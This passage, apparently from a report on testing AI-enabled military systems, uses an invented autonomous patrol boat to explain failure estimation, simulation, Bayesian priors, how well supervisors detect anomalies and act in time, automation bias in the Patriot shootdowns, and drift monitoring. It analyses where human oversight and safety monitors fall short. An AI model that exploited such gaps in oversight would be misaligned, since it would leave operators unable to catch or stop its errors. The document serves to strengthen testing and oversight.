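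The log also has to include repeats. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn that public archives of defects are unsuitable because people tend to file each defect once, however many users encounter it. A test log would have the same problem if a tester saw the boat circle a buoy for the fourth time and left it out, assuming everybody already knew. But if one patch of glare triggers five entries in a minute, the testers should probably count them as one event. The estimator does not account for severity, so the 22.5 per cent covers both harmless detours and dangerous turns.

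Programmers also use this estimator when a machine generates the tests. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how the estimator can put an upper bound on the chance that the next generated input will expose an error, even if the campaign has exposed none so far. But that chance depends on how the machine generates inputs, which may bear little relation to how people use the system. After a million random harbour scenes, the navy could be confident that errors are rare in generated scenes but still not know how often they would occur in the real harbour.

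Predictions further ahead are less reliable. *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014) discusses an extension by Good and Toulmin that estimates the chance of a new kind after a further batch of observations. This estimate can fail badly when the batch is large compared with the original sample. Suppose the boat's log has seven kinds seen twice, three seen three times and two seen four times, besides the nine seen once. The formula gives an 8 per cent chance that the next event will be new after 20 more events, but minus 420 per cent after 120 more. The 40 events can help the navy plan its next few weeks of testing, but they cannot support a forecast for years of service.

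### Covering combinations of conditions

Testers can choose conditions systematically instead of waiting for surprises. Suppose they identify ten factors that might affect the boat, such as the light, the sea state, the type of craft and its movement, and divide each into four levels. Testing all 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations at two missions a day would take more than 1,400 years.

Many faults depend on only one or two factors, so a common compromise is to test every pair of levels from different factors at least once. The ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, which makes 720 combinations in all. Each mission uses one level of each factor, so it covers 45 of these combinations. Covering all 720 therefore takes at least 16 missions, and a good schedule needs only a few dozen, which fits within the navy's 60.

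Pairwise coverage can miss faults that require three or more conditions. The near collision on mission 23 required a craft with no label, movement towards the boat, and another craft that the boat had just finished identifying. Suppose these three conditions are levels of three different factors among the ten. There are 64 ways to combine the levels of three factors, and a schedule of 30 missions can include at most 30 of them. The schedule could therefore cover every pair of levels and still have less than an even chance of including the dangerous combination.

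Pairwise testing has other gaps. A single trial has a 50% chance of missing a fault that appears half the time. Factors that nobody listed remain untested, as do differences within a level, such as between a light breeze and no wind if both count as "calm". The order of events may also matter. The share of pairs covered can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because rare and common combinations count equally.

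The Department of Defense manual lists combinatorial testing among the recent advances that testers should base their work on. It defines the technique as aiming to test "all possible interactions" of a system's inputs, but a practical schedule can't cover them all for ten factors. The navy also can't control when fog or ferries appear in a working harbour, but it can record the level of each factor on every mission, list the pairs of levels that haven't yet occurred together, and use some of the remaining missions to look for them.

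#### Measuring the diversity of test data

The manual also requires operational test agencies to define what makes a test adequate, and suggests two kinds of measure for systems that learn from data. One measures diversity, meaning how much the test data differ from the training data. The other compares the combinations of features in the test data with those in the real operating environment. The manual sets no threshold for either and lets agencies choose other measures.

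Each measure compensates for a weakness in the other. If the test images are too similar to the training images, a system could do well by memorising. Photographs of giraffes would greatly increase the diversity of the test set but reveal nothing useful about a harbour patrol. Agencies therefore need images that differ from the training data in the same ways that the harbour does. Suppose a month of harbour video contains 600 of the 720 pairs of levels, and the test images contain 540 of those. The test data then cover 90 per cent of the pairs that occur in the harbour, but the 60 missing pairs could include the most dangerous one.

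Deciding what counts as a feature is also hard for a learned component. Testers can label light and weather, but a network may respond to textures that have no name. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Continuously Evolving Systems* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023), research sponsored by DOT&E, describes work on a method that learns a representation of the data and measures combinations within it. The method may capture differences that people overlook, but testers would still have to check whether gaps in the representation correspond to mistakes at sea.

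A large and varied set of images cannot replace missions. Ten thousand frames recorded over 12 mornings sample only those mornings, and they do not show how the boat's steering or its supervisor would respond.

### Searching for failures in simulation

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) acknowledges that live testing of every combat scenario "is simply not feasible" and supports wider use of simulation. The department's manual requires test plans to include simulation, partly to cover "infrequent and dangerous conditions", which are the hardest to test at sea.

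One approach, adaptive stress testing, uses a search algorithm to find sequences of events that end in failure. For the boat, the algorithm might vary the speed and heading of a simulated dinghy, the glare on the camera and small errors in the distance estimate. After each run, it favours changes that bring the two craft closer together and penalises unlikely events, such as a dinghy travelling at 200 knots. In an afternoon, it may find a collision that would take years to occur in ordinary traffic.

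Such a search shows that a failure is possible in the simulator, but not how often it will happen. A hundred collisions may all have the same cause, and their number depends on how long the search ran. If the search finds no collisions, the boat may be safe, or the search may have got stuck among scenarios that don't lead to one. The results are most useful for adding to the list of predictions and suggesting live missions.

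Testers can estimate the failure rate with importance sampling. They simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur in the harbour, then weight each result to compensate. The weight is the probability of a condition in the harbour divided by its probability in the simulation. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose one encounter in 200 in the harbour involves an unlabelled craft moving towards the boat. The navy simulates 10,000 encounters, half of them of this type. The boat collides in 1,000 of those 5,000 runs and in none of the others, so the raw collision rate is 10 per cent. Each collision has a weight of 0.005/0.5 = 0.01, so the estimate for the harbour is 1,000 × 0.01/10,000, or one collision per 1,000 encounters. The typical error in this estimate is about 3 per cent. If the navy had simulated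 10,000 encounters in their natural proportions, without importance sampling, it would have seen only about ten collisions, and the typical error would have been about a third.

This precision assumes the model is correct. If approaching craft are really four times as common as the navy assumed, the collision rate is also four times as high, and running more simulations would not reveal the mistake. The 5,000 ordinary encounters produced no collisions, but by the rule of three their collision rate could still be as high as 0.06 per cent, more than half the main estimate. Salako and Muhammad note that researchers have applied importance sampling to self-driving cars, but that such methods typically need a validated simulation or detailed data that testers may not have.

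A simulator may also give the wrong result for a particular encounter. Simulated water may lack the glare that confuses a real camera, while a poorly drawn inflatable may confuse the vision component when a real one would not. DOT&E wants testers to compare simulated predictions with physical tests. The navy could recreate its 60 missions in the simulator and see whether the boat behaves the same way. Agreement would support using the simulator mostly for ordinary conditions, but the navy needs it mainly for extreme ones. In their review of the field, Freeman and colleagues found that methods for expressing uncertainty in simulations work fairly well when the probabilities are known. How to express uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge is still an open problem.

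Porter and colleagues observe that some systems are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly. For these, they suggest a gradual approach modelled on the training of doctors. A military would first field the least risky capability under supervision, and the system would record what it would have done with the riskier ones. The patrol boat might at first only observe unknown craft, while its software logged the approaches it would have made. This would give the navy real harbour images without a risk of collision, although the other craft would not be reacting to an actual approach.

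### Using earlier evidence

Before the test, the navy already has results from the developer, from developmental testing and from simulations, which it can use through Bayesian statistics. An assessor first describes how likely each failure rate seems before the test, called a prior distribution, and then updates it with the test results. Freeman and colleagues developed Bayesian methods for combining contractor, developmental and operational tests with simulations, so that the department could field weapons sooner.

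When trials produce few or no failures, the conclusion can depend almost entirely on the prior. Suppose the boat's developer reports about 1,000 simulated missions without a collision, and the navy treats each as equivalent to a real one. Before the boat has sailed, the navy can claim with 95 per cent probability that the collision rate is below 0.30 per cent. After 60 missions at sea without a collision, that limit falls to 0.28 per cent, so the operational test has barely changed the conclusion. Now suppose the engineers assumed in the simulator, as they did in the stopping rule, that other craft stay still. The 1,000 runs could not then have revealed the fault that nearly caused a collision on mission 23.

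The navy could give the simulations less weight. If it counted each one as a twentieth of a real mission, the limit after the test would be 2.7 per cent. But choosing a twentieth is a judgement, and someone who wants the boat approved could argue for a tenth.

Zhao and colleagues use a more cautious method, called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor does not have to describe every possible rate, and states only what the evidence can support, such as being 80 per cent confident that the boat collides on no more than one mission in 1,000. The method considers every prior consistent with that statement and reports the least favourable result. For *n* clean missions, the confidence that the rate is no higher than *b* is at least

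θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ],

where θ is the initial confidence that the rate is no higher than a stricter target, ε. With θ at 80 per cent, ε at 0.1 per cent and *b* at 1 per cent, 60 clean missions raise the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most 1 per cent to 87 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent takes 173 clean missions, compared with 299 under the ordinary calculation. If the initial confidence is only 50 per cent, it takes 326. (The two kinds of "95 per cent" have different meanings, so the comparison is only a rough guide to effort.)

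This method prevents assessors from hiding assumptions in a conveniently chosen curve, but they still have to justify the initial 80 per cent. A co-author of this work conceded in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post from December 2025, that strong safety claims are still hard to prove and depend heavily on the confidence people had before operation began.

A single failure can undo much of this confidence. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor that can make two kinds of error, intervening when there is no danger or failing to intervene when there is. Distinguishing between the two made no difference to the result until a failure occurred, and then it made an enormous difference. If the assessor could not rule out that a good monitor would never make one of the two errors, no amount of further clean operation could restore the lost confidence. Under the least favourable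 prior, for example, the monitor could be good only if it never gave false alarms, so one false alarm ruled that out. If the assessor had evidence that even good monitors sometimes make both errors, confidence could recover, but this could take about a thousand times as many clean trials as a calculation that ignored the type of error would suggest. The targets in the study were illustrative and far stricter than any the navy would set for a patrol boat. Even so, testers who write only "monitor failed" in the log may later draw too optimistic a conclusion.

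DOT&E promises in its 2026 report to use data from a system's whole life, including contractor testing and early operational use. The extra data could partly make up for the weakness of a short test. But a prior based on data from the people who build and buy a weapon can bring their interest in good results back into the evaluation. Testers can show how much the prior affects the result by fixing it before the test and reporting the result with and without it. For the boat, the limits would be 0.28 per cent with the prior and 4.9 per cent without it, which would show that nearly all the reassurance came from the developer's simulator.

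## Whether operators notice and can intervene

In the invented example, the navy relies on the supervisor ashore to catch whatever the patrol boat's software gets wrong. The Department of Defense manual requires test agencies to evaluate users' ability to recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it, but leaves the method to them.

### Four steps against the clock

To stop the boat, the supervisor has to notice something odd, understand what the boat is doing, decide to act and press the button. Stopping it prevents harm only if the supervisor completes all four steps in the time available, so testers need to time each one.

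On mission 23, the boat turned towards its support craft at 10:42:07, and the supervisor pressed stop 19 seconds later. Testers could use an eye tracker, a recording of her display and an interview to divide those 19 seconds into stages.

| Step | What the supervisor did | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Saw the picture swing round | 8 |
| Understand | Realised that the boat was heading for the support craft | 6 |
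| Decide | Wondered whether a stop would spoil the mission | 3 |
| Act | Reached for the button and pressed it | 2 |

The boat had to start braking within about 9 seconds of the turn to stay 50 metres from the support craft, and within about 14 seconds to stop before hitting it. The operator was ten seconds too late to keep that distance and five seconds too late to stop short of the craft. A better-placed button would have saved her two seconds at most. A line on the display showing where the boat was heading might have saved most of the six seconds she spent working that out, and a standing order to stop whenever in doubt might have saved the three she spent hesitating.

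Testers should report how often supervisors act in time, because an average can hide the slow responses. Suppose supervisors have 14 seconds to intervene. If they take 8 seconds nine times out of ten and 30 seconds the tenth time, the average is about 10 seconds, but one response in ten comes too late.

Sparrow and colleagues warn that machine decisions may sometimes be too rapid or too remote for adequate human oversight. They also discuss an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian at night in 2018 even though a safety driver was on board. The crash shows that having a person at the controls is not a sufficient safeguard.

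### Measuring whether people notice

Mission 23 was a single event, so it can't show how often supervisors notice trouble. Testers can measure this by inserting anomalies into trials, most safely in a simulator or a replayed recording.

Suppose the supervisor watches 100 two-minute stretches of patrol, and testers have altered the boat's behaviour in 20 of them. She presses stop in 14 of the 20 altered stretches and in 8 of the 80 normal ones. Her hit rate is 0.70 and her false-alarm rate is 0.10.

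The hit rate is misleading on its own, because a supervisor who pressed stop every time would score 100 per cent. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study this kind of judgement, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to respond. It assumes that each stretch gives the supervisor some impression of oddness, and that she presses stop when the impression exceeds her personal threshold. Normal stretches produce impressions that vary around one average, and anomalous stretches produce impressions that vary around a higher one. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"):

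d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate) = 0.524 − (−1.282) = 1.81.

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of zero means the operator can't tell anomalies from normal behaviour at all.

Suppose a second supervisor catches 18 of the 20 anomalies but also stops the boat in 40 of the 80 normal stretches. His hit rate is 0.90, but his d′ is only 1.28. He catches more anomalies because he stops the boat more readily, and a navy that chose supervisors by hit rate would pick the one who appears worse at telling anomalies from normal behaviour.

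One hundred trials are too few to tell whether the two supervisors differ in d′. The 95 per cent interval for the first supervisor's d′ runs from about 1.1 to 2.5, which includes the second supervisor's score. The measure also doesn't account for the consequences of errors. The navy might prefer the second supervisor's habits if a needless stop only wastes a minute, but would not if it leaves the boat drifting in front of a ferry.

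### Trust that matches the system

How closely a supervisor watches the boat depends partly on how much she trusts it. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025), a briefing prepared in support of the Pentagon's developmental testing office, distinguishes trust, a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, a property of the system. It takes both definitions from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The quoted definition of trustworthiness mainly concerns keeping information confidential, intact and available, so it helps little in judging whether a boat will keep its distance.

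A person's trust in a system is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs in the conditions she faces. The Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems lists calibrated trust among the things to test. Under the manual, operational testers evaluate "the existence of confidence" between user and system. That wording doesn't require the confidence to be justified, so a supervisor with complete confidence in a dangerous boat would satisfy it.

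Testers could measure calibration by asking the supervisor, before each stretch, how likely the boat is to keep its distance. Suppose she answers 95 per cent every time, and the boat succeeds in 97 per cent of stretches in good light but only 70 per cent with a low sun. Her trust is about right in good light and far too high in glare. Too little trust is also a problem, since a supervisor who stopped the boat during its detour round the moored barge would have interrupted a sound manoeuvre.

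Too much trust can lead to automation bias. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, defines this as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. According to Hawley, it leads people to stop monitoring properly and to accept the machine's recommendations without thinking.

To test for automation bias on the boat, the navy could randomly divide its sailors into two groups and show both the same 40 clips, one group with the vision component's labels on the screen and the other with only the video. Suppose the labels are wrong in ten clips, and the group without labels notices the danger in seven of those ten, but the group with labels notices it in only five. The wrong labels would then have made sailors miss the danger in two more clips. Testers would also need to compare the other 30 clips, because correct labels may help sailors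 more than wrong ones harm them.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. Its crew sits in a van and mostly supervises automatic processes. According to Hawley, US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and the other two were against friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

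The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. Patriot's software classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, including whether they answered an electronic identification query. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were very broad because they covered many missile types from around the world. As the Tornado began to descend, its flight profile met those criteria.

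The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and had few ways to discover that it was a Tornado aircraft. The Tornado did not answer the identification query, but this was hardly independent evidence, since the software used the same lack of an answer to classify it. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that the Tornado crew did not know about. The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew lacked a full picture of the surrounding airspace. They also lacked the codes for a second identification method.

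The inquiry estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley gives less than ten seconds, perhaps because he measured from a different point. If the longer estimate is right, waiting might have been the best intervention, since the inquiry concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

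On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Hawley reports that the system had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook it for an incoming missile. Extra people do not provide an independent check if they all rely on the same faulty information, but the public summary of the investigation did not establish whether the crews did. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the summary gave no reason for the error. The summary stated that soldiers had violated launch procedures but did not explain how.

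#### What the inquiries blamed

The official accounts of the Tornado shootdown differ in emphasis. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed identification equipment and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry also found that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed those rules among eight groups of contributory factors, along with the software's criteria, the crew's training and the routes given to aircraft.

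The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed the whole campaign and judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. But it found that the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks rather than the war crews were fighting. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a very rare error was likely to kill someone. The board recommended more operator control.

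More control helps only if operators have the skills to use it. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged in a briefing that for 12 years it had trained Patriot officers mainly to deal with ballistic missiles. Some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had atrophied.

Hawley found that operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but developers did not fully fix the problem, and information about it did not reach operator training. Everyone assumed that crews would compensate, but no test checked this. He attributes this partly to the Army treating soldiers' performance as a support issue and leaving it out of its measures of how well the system worked. Hawley worked on the Army programme for fitting systems to their users, so he has an interest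 in giving such work more weight, but he also criticises that programme for missing the problem.

Testers have reason to examine the conditions in which a person decided to fire, even when an inquiry blames that person. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s and hit one. According to Task & Purpose, the investigation called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" but added that action at several levels could have prevented it. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that rushed training and failed equipment contributed.

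### Participants who expect trouble

People in a test usually know that something may go wrong. In the invented trial, one stretch in five contained an anomaly. A supervisor on routine duty might go weeks without seeing one, so she would probably want stronger signs of trouble before pressing stop.

Suppose an operator raises her threshold for reporting anomalies until her false-alarm rate falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. If her ability to tell good behaviour from bad (d′) stays at 1.81, her hit rate falls from 70 per cent to 30 per cent, so she now misses most anomalies. In practice her d′ might fall too, because attention tends to wander on a quiet watch.

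One remedy is to give each sailor a single unannounced anomaly during what seems to be an ordinary shift. The sailors could agree months in advance that this might happen. But each sailor can be surprised only once, so the navy needs many sailors. If 11 out of 20 notice the anomaly, the hit rate is 55 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 32 to 77 per cent.

Poor training can also distort test results. Hawley describes an operational test of new Patriot software that the Army developed after the friendly-fire incidents of 2003. The soldiers completed their training events before the test but did not reach the required standard, and similar incidents were still far too frequent during the test. Testers often rewrote events to work around the soldiers' weaknesses, which Hawley regards as a way to hide that nobody can learn much from the test. When soldiers are badly prepared,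 testers can't tell how much of a poor result is due to the system and how much to the training. They should therefore check the supervisors' skills before the first mission and record them with the results.

### Missions that somebody stopped

After mission 23, the navy in the example posts a range safety officer with his own stop button. He uses it on five of the remaining 37 missions because the boat seems to be getting too close to another craft. Nobody knows whether the boat would have turned away a second later or hit someone. The coxswain's swerve on mission 23 also prevented testers from seeing how the encounter would have ended.

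The records of these six missions end before the outcome, so they count as neither successes nor failures. Statisticians call such observations censored. The safety officer stopped the boat because it looked dangerous, so leaving these missions out removes the ones most likely to have ended badly. Testers could reasonably leave them out if a fuel leak had cut them short, since a leak is unrelated to how close the boat is to another craft.

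The table compares five ways of treating them. The last column gives the upper limit on collisions per mission, calculated the same way as for the zero-collision record but adjusted for any collisions counted.

| Treatment of the six missions | Collisions counted | 95 per cent upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as clean | 0 in 60 | 4.9% |
| Leave them out | 0 in 54 | 5.4% |
| Count them all as collisions | 6 in 60 | 18.8% |
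| Replay them in simulation | 1 in 60 | 7.7% |
| Report both extremes | 0 to 6 in 60 | 4.9% to 18.8% |

Counting every stop as a collision is cautious, but it counts a nervous safety officer's unnecessary stops against the boat. It may also discourage the officer from pressing the button when he should. Simulation makes better use of the data. In the example, the navy removes the human action from each recording and simulates what would have happened next. Only mission 23 of the six ends in a collision. That result depends on how the simulated craft behave, and a real fisherman might have steered away or panicked.

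The best course is to report both extremes, with the simulated result as an estimate between them, so that readers can see how much of the conclusion depends on the simulator. Testers can narrow the gap between the extremes by agreeing on a written rule for when to stop the boat, so that the officer does not act on vague unease. If the software keeps computing and logging its decisions after a stop, testers can at least see what it would have tried next.

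It also matters who intervened. Operational effectiveness concerns the unit as well as the machine, so if the ordinary supervisor stops the boat in time, the unit has succeeded, although testers should still log the boat's behaviour. The safety officer will not be there when the boat is in service. If the safety officer stops the boat first, testers lose evidence about the boat and never learn whether the supervisor would have acted in time.

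### Safety limits on the test range

Range-safety rules are meant to prevent accidents, but they also keep testers from seeing some failures. The navy's speed cap and its 300-metre distance for the support craft protect people, but they make another encounter like the one on mission 23 much less likely.

*Safe and Effective* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends broadening the department's test-safety policies to account for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It argues that this would make testing more efficient, because these systems pose a different risk to human life than traditional crewed systems do. If an uncrewed aircraft crashes in an empty desert, the navy or air force loses money and time, but no pilot dies. The report acknowledges that failures of large systems may still carry financial and operational risks.

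The proposal makes sense in an empty desert, but removing the crew does not protect other people nearby. The hypothetical boat endangered a coxswain and two technicians, and in the 2025 accident at Channel Islands Harbor, an uncrewed boat capsized a crewed one. Sparrow and colleagues expect autonomy to make test ranges more hazardous. A machine may also travel further in an unexpected direction than a range officer has allowed for, so it could need a larger clear area than a crewed boat.

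The manual requires test plans to consider range safety but does not specify how much risk is acceptable. A navy that wants to see failures could start by relaxing the rules that protect equipment and keeping those that protect people. It could close off a stretch of water, send a remote-controlled inflatable towards the boat at 4 metres per second, and order the safety officer not to intervene unless the boat heads for the edge of the closed area. If the boat hit the inflatable, the navy would learn what the software does when nobody stops it. It would lose the inflatable, and the boat might be damaged.

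Such a trial would still lack the ordinary traffic that makes an operational test realistic, and a remote-controlled inflatable can't react as a frightened fisherman would. The navy would therefore also need the harbour missions, with the safety officer in place.

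## Systems that change after the test

Suppose that after the 60 missions, the developer of the invented patrol boat writes the new stopping rule and retrains the vision component to recognise inflatables. The navy now has software version 5, but all its test evidence comes from version 4. Even if the developer had changed nothing, the evidence would slowly become less reliable as the harbour and the people in it changed.

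### Four ways a test result goes stale

Retraining can make a model worse at things it used to do well. This is hardest to manage when a system retrains itself in service, which the Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems calls dynamic learning. The guidebook says the problem is not yet widespread, but warns that test results for such a system give "only a snapshot". In its example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and afterwards avoids brown surfaces, a habit that testers might barely notice until the vehicle has to cross brown ground. New training can also overwrite nearly all of a model's original training, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. The system is most likely to lose its ability to handle rare but important situations, because it seldom practises them. Still, the guidebook warns that ruling out dynamic learning altogether carries a risk, since an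 enemy may exploit a system that always responds in the same way.

A model can also stay the same while the equipment around it changes. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), a research report sponsored by DOT&E, warns that machine-learning libraries change quickly and that incompatible versions can introduce bugs. It adds that converting or compressing a model for other hardware can make it slower without making it fail. If a replacement computer on the boat took half a second longer to process each image, the labels could be as accurate as before, but a craft closing at 9 metres per second would be 4.5 metres nearer when the boat reacted. A test that scored only the labels would not detect the delay.

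The system may stay the same while its environment changes. DOT&E gives the example of a system tested for the Middle East and then sent to the Pacific, where the weather, light and traffic may be unlike anything in its test. Such a move requires an order, which can prompt a review of the evidence. A gradual change in one place, such as a few more dinghies each month, is easier to miss because nobody orders it.

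Finally, both users and the people who encounter a system adapt to it. A supervisor who has watched 200 uneventful patrols will probably watch the next one less closely than she did during the test. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a checklist for responsible AI, calls for monitoring lost skills, human error and misuse as well as drift. Fishermen may also change their behaviour if they discover that the boat stops whenever they approach, and start driving at it to clear it out of their way.

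### Measuring a change in traffic

To detect drift, the navy has to record a baseline during the test, take the same measurement in service, calculate the difference and investigate the cause. Suppose it counts the types of craft that the boat meets. One common measure of the difference is the population stability index,

PSI = Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ) × ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ),

where *q*ᵢ is the share of type *i* in the test and *p*ᵢ is its share in service.

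| Type of craft | Share in test | Share in service | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing boats | 50% | 30% | −0.20 × ln(0.30/0.50) = 0.102 |
| Ferries | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Dinghies | 20% | 40% | 0.20 × ln(0.40/0.20) = 0.139 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.24 |

The index comes from banking, where lenders use it to check whether current borrowers still resemble those used to build a credit model. In *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) trace the usual thresholds to a 1994 work by Lewis. Below 0.10 a lender does nothing, between 0.10 and 0.25 it investigates, and above 0.25 it may have to rebuild the model. By that convention, the boat's 0.24 calls for an investigation. But Minitab's software documentation, *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, treats 0.2 as a severe difference, so another analyst could judge the same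 harbour differently. As Yurdakul (2018) points out in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, people apply such rules of thumb without regard to how often they raise false alarms or miss real changes.

The same index is stronger evidence of change when it comes from more observations. If the traffic has not changed, *n* × PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution, where *n* is the number of craft observed in service. With three types of craft, *n* × PSI then exceeds 5.99 only 5 per cent of the time. An index of 0.24 from 20 craft gives 4.8, which could easily be chance, but the same index from 200 craft gives 48, which almost certainly is not. This calculation assumes that the sightings are independent and the test shares are exact, although the test was only a sample. In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues with ten categories and 50 observations, the index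 reached 0.25 in 24 per cent of samples even though nothing had changed.

One proposal is to decide beforehand how much any category's share may change, say by five percentage points, and then test whether the actual change is larger. This seems to suit a patrol boat better than a threshold borrowed from lending does, because the navy could set a tight tolerance for dinghies, which the boat handles badly, and a loose one for ferries.

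### Small changes that add up

When change is slow, each week looks much like the last. A cumulative-sum chart helps by adding up small departures from normal. Each week, the analyst calculates

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − μ − *k*),

where *x*ₜ is this week's measurement, μ is the average from the test and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total never falls below zero, and an alarm sounds when it exceeds a limit, *h*.

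Suppose the vision component failed to identify 5 per cent of craft in a typical week, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The navy sets *k* at 0.5 and *h* at 5. The share of unidentified craft then rises by 0.2 percentage points a week. Without random variation, the total stays at zero for two weeks, reaches 1.6 in week 6 and passes the limit of 5 in week 10, at 6.4. A simpler rule, triggered only by a single week three standard deviations above average, would have taken 15 weeks.

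If the weekly results were independent and followed a bell curve, these settings would produce a false alarm about once in 18 years. Bad weather can last for several weeks, so the navy should expect more frequent false alarms. It could raise *h* to reduce them, but would then learn of real changes later.

### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

A change in the traffic may or may not reduce the boat's performance. If its vision component identified fishing boats, ferries and dinghies equally well, the shift towards dinghies would leave its accuracy unchanged. If it instead correctly identified 98 per cent of fishing boats, 96 per cent of ferries and 80 per cent of dinghies, its overall accuracy would fall from 93.8 to 90.2 per cent, with no change to the software. The index is 0.24 in both cases, so somebody still has to check the effect on performance.

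The index can also miss a real change, which is more worrying. In service, the boat's own vision component usually counts the craft, and it may count them wrongly. If the traffic has shifted to 30 per cent fishing boats, 30 per cent ferries and 40 per cent dinghies, but the component now mistakes half of the dinghies for fishing boats, it will report 50, 30 and 20 per cent. These are the same shares as in the test, so the index will be zero. An independent count from a harbour camera would reveal the error, unless the camera's software made the same mistake.

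The right answer can change even when the images do not. Engineers call this concept drift, and comparing images cannot detect it. For example, if the harbour master ordered all vessels to stay 100 metres away from boats flying a diving flag, a manoeuvre that was correct last month would become wrong.

### Nobody knows the right answer

The surest way to detect worse performance is to compare the boat's classifications with what the objects actually were, but in service that information is often missing. The boat may log a distant object as a buoy and sail on without anyone checking. Unlike a bank, which eventually finds out whether a borrower repaid, the boat's operators may never learn whether the classification was right.

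The navy could have experts review recordings after each patrol. They would have time to compare the video with other records, but the boat may repeat a mistake for weeks before they find it. Some objects will also be too blurry to identify, however often the experts watch the video.

Reviewing a random sample takes less work. With 400 sightings and an error rate of about 5 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly two percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large decline in accuracy. But as with the monitor's unflagged seconds, a random sample is little help in finding rare mistakes.

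Supervisors' reports are quick and tend to concern events that matter. But supervisors report only what they notice, and they may stop reporting odd turns once they are used to them. A fall in reports could mean that the boat has improved or that the supervisors have stopped paying attention. A random sample can help distinguish these explanations, so the navy needs both the reports and the sample, along with a full review of every stop and near collision.

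### What should trigger a new test

The Department of Defense manual, which requires a monitoring plan and criteria for retesting, also requires test plans to relate changes in performance to earlier tests. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever a possible unanticipated risk appears. Most of the paper's writers work in the Pentagon's AI office. They leave the details to each programme, and for the invented boat the details might look like this:

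| Change | Trigger | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained vision component | Every new version, before any boat receives it | Recorded images, simulated encounters, then selected missions at sea |
| New computer, camera or software library | Any replacement that is not identical | Image quality, reaction time and the stop command |
| New harbour | The order to move | Missions in that harbour, starting with conditions absent from the first test |
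| Drift in the same harbour | A shift beyond the agreed tolerance, or a cumulative-sum alarm | Recent video, then missions with the craft that have become more common |
| Supervisors' habits | Slower reactions in unannounced drills | Trials of supervisors with inserted anomalies |

A trigger is useful only if somebody can still run the test. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems tells programmes to ask whether they will keep enough of the staff and equipment from the original test to retrain and evaluate the model later. If the navy disbanded its test team after mission 60 and let the simulator's licence lapse, it would struggle to retest the system after an alarm in the second year of service.

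Testing everything after every change can also be expensive, impractical or infeasible, as Pomales, Morris-King and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Enhancing Evaluation and Testing of AI-Enabled Systems in the DoD*. They suggest automating tests, building data collection into the system and drawing diagrams that show which other parts depend on the model. These are reasonable ideas, but the researchers had not yet measured how much these help testers.

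### Testing a new version against an old one

Regression testing is straightforward for most conventional software because each old test either passes or fails. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center observes that testers usually judge learned models by their overall performance on a set of cases. Overall performance can hide a dangerous change in how a model handles individual cases.

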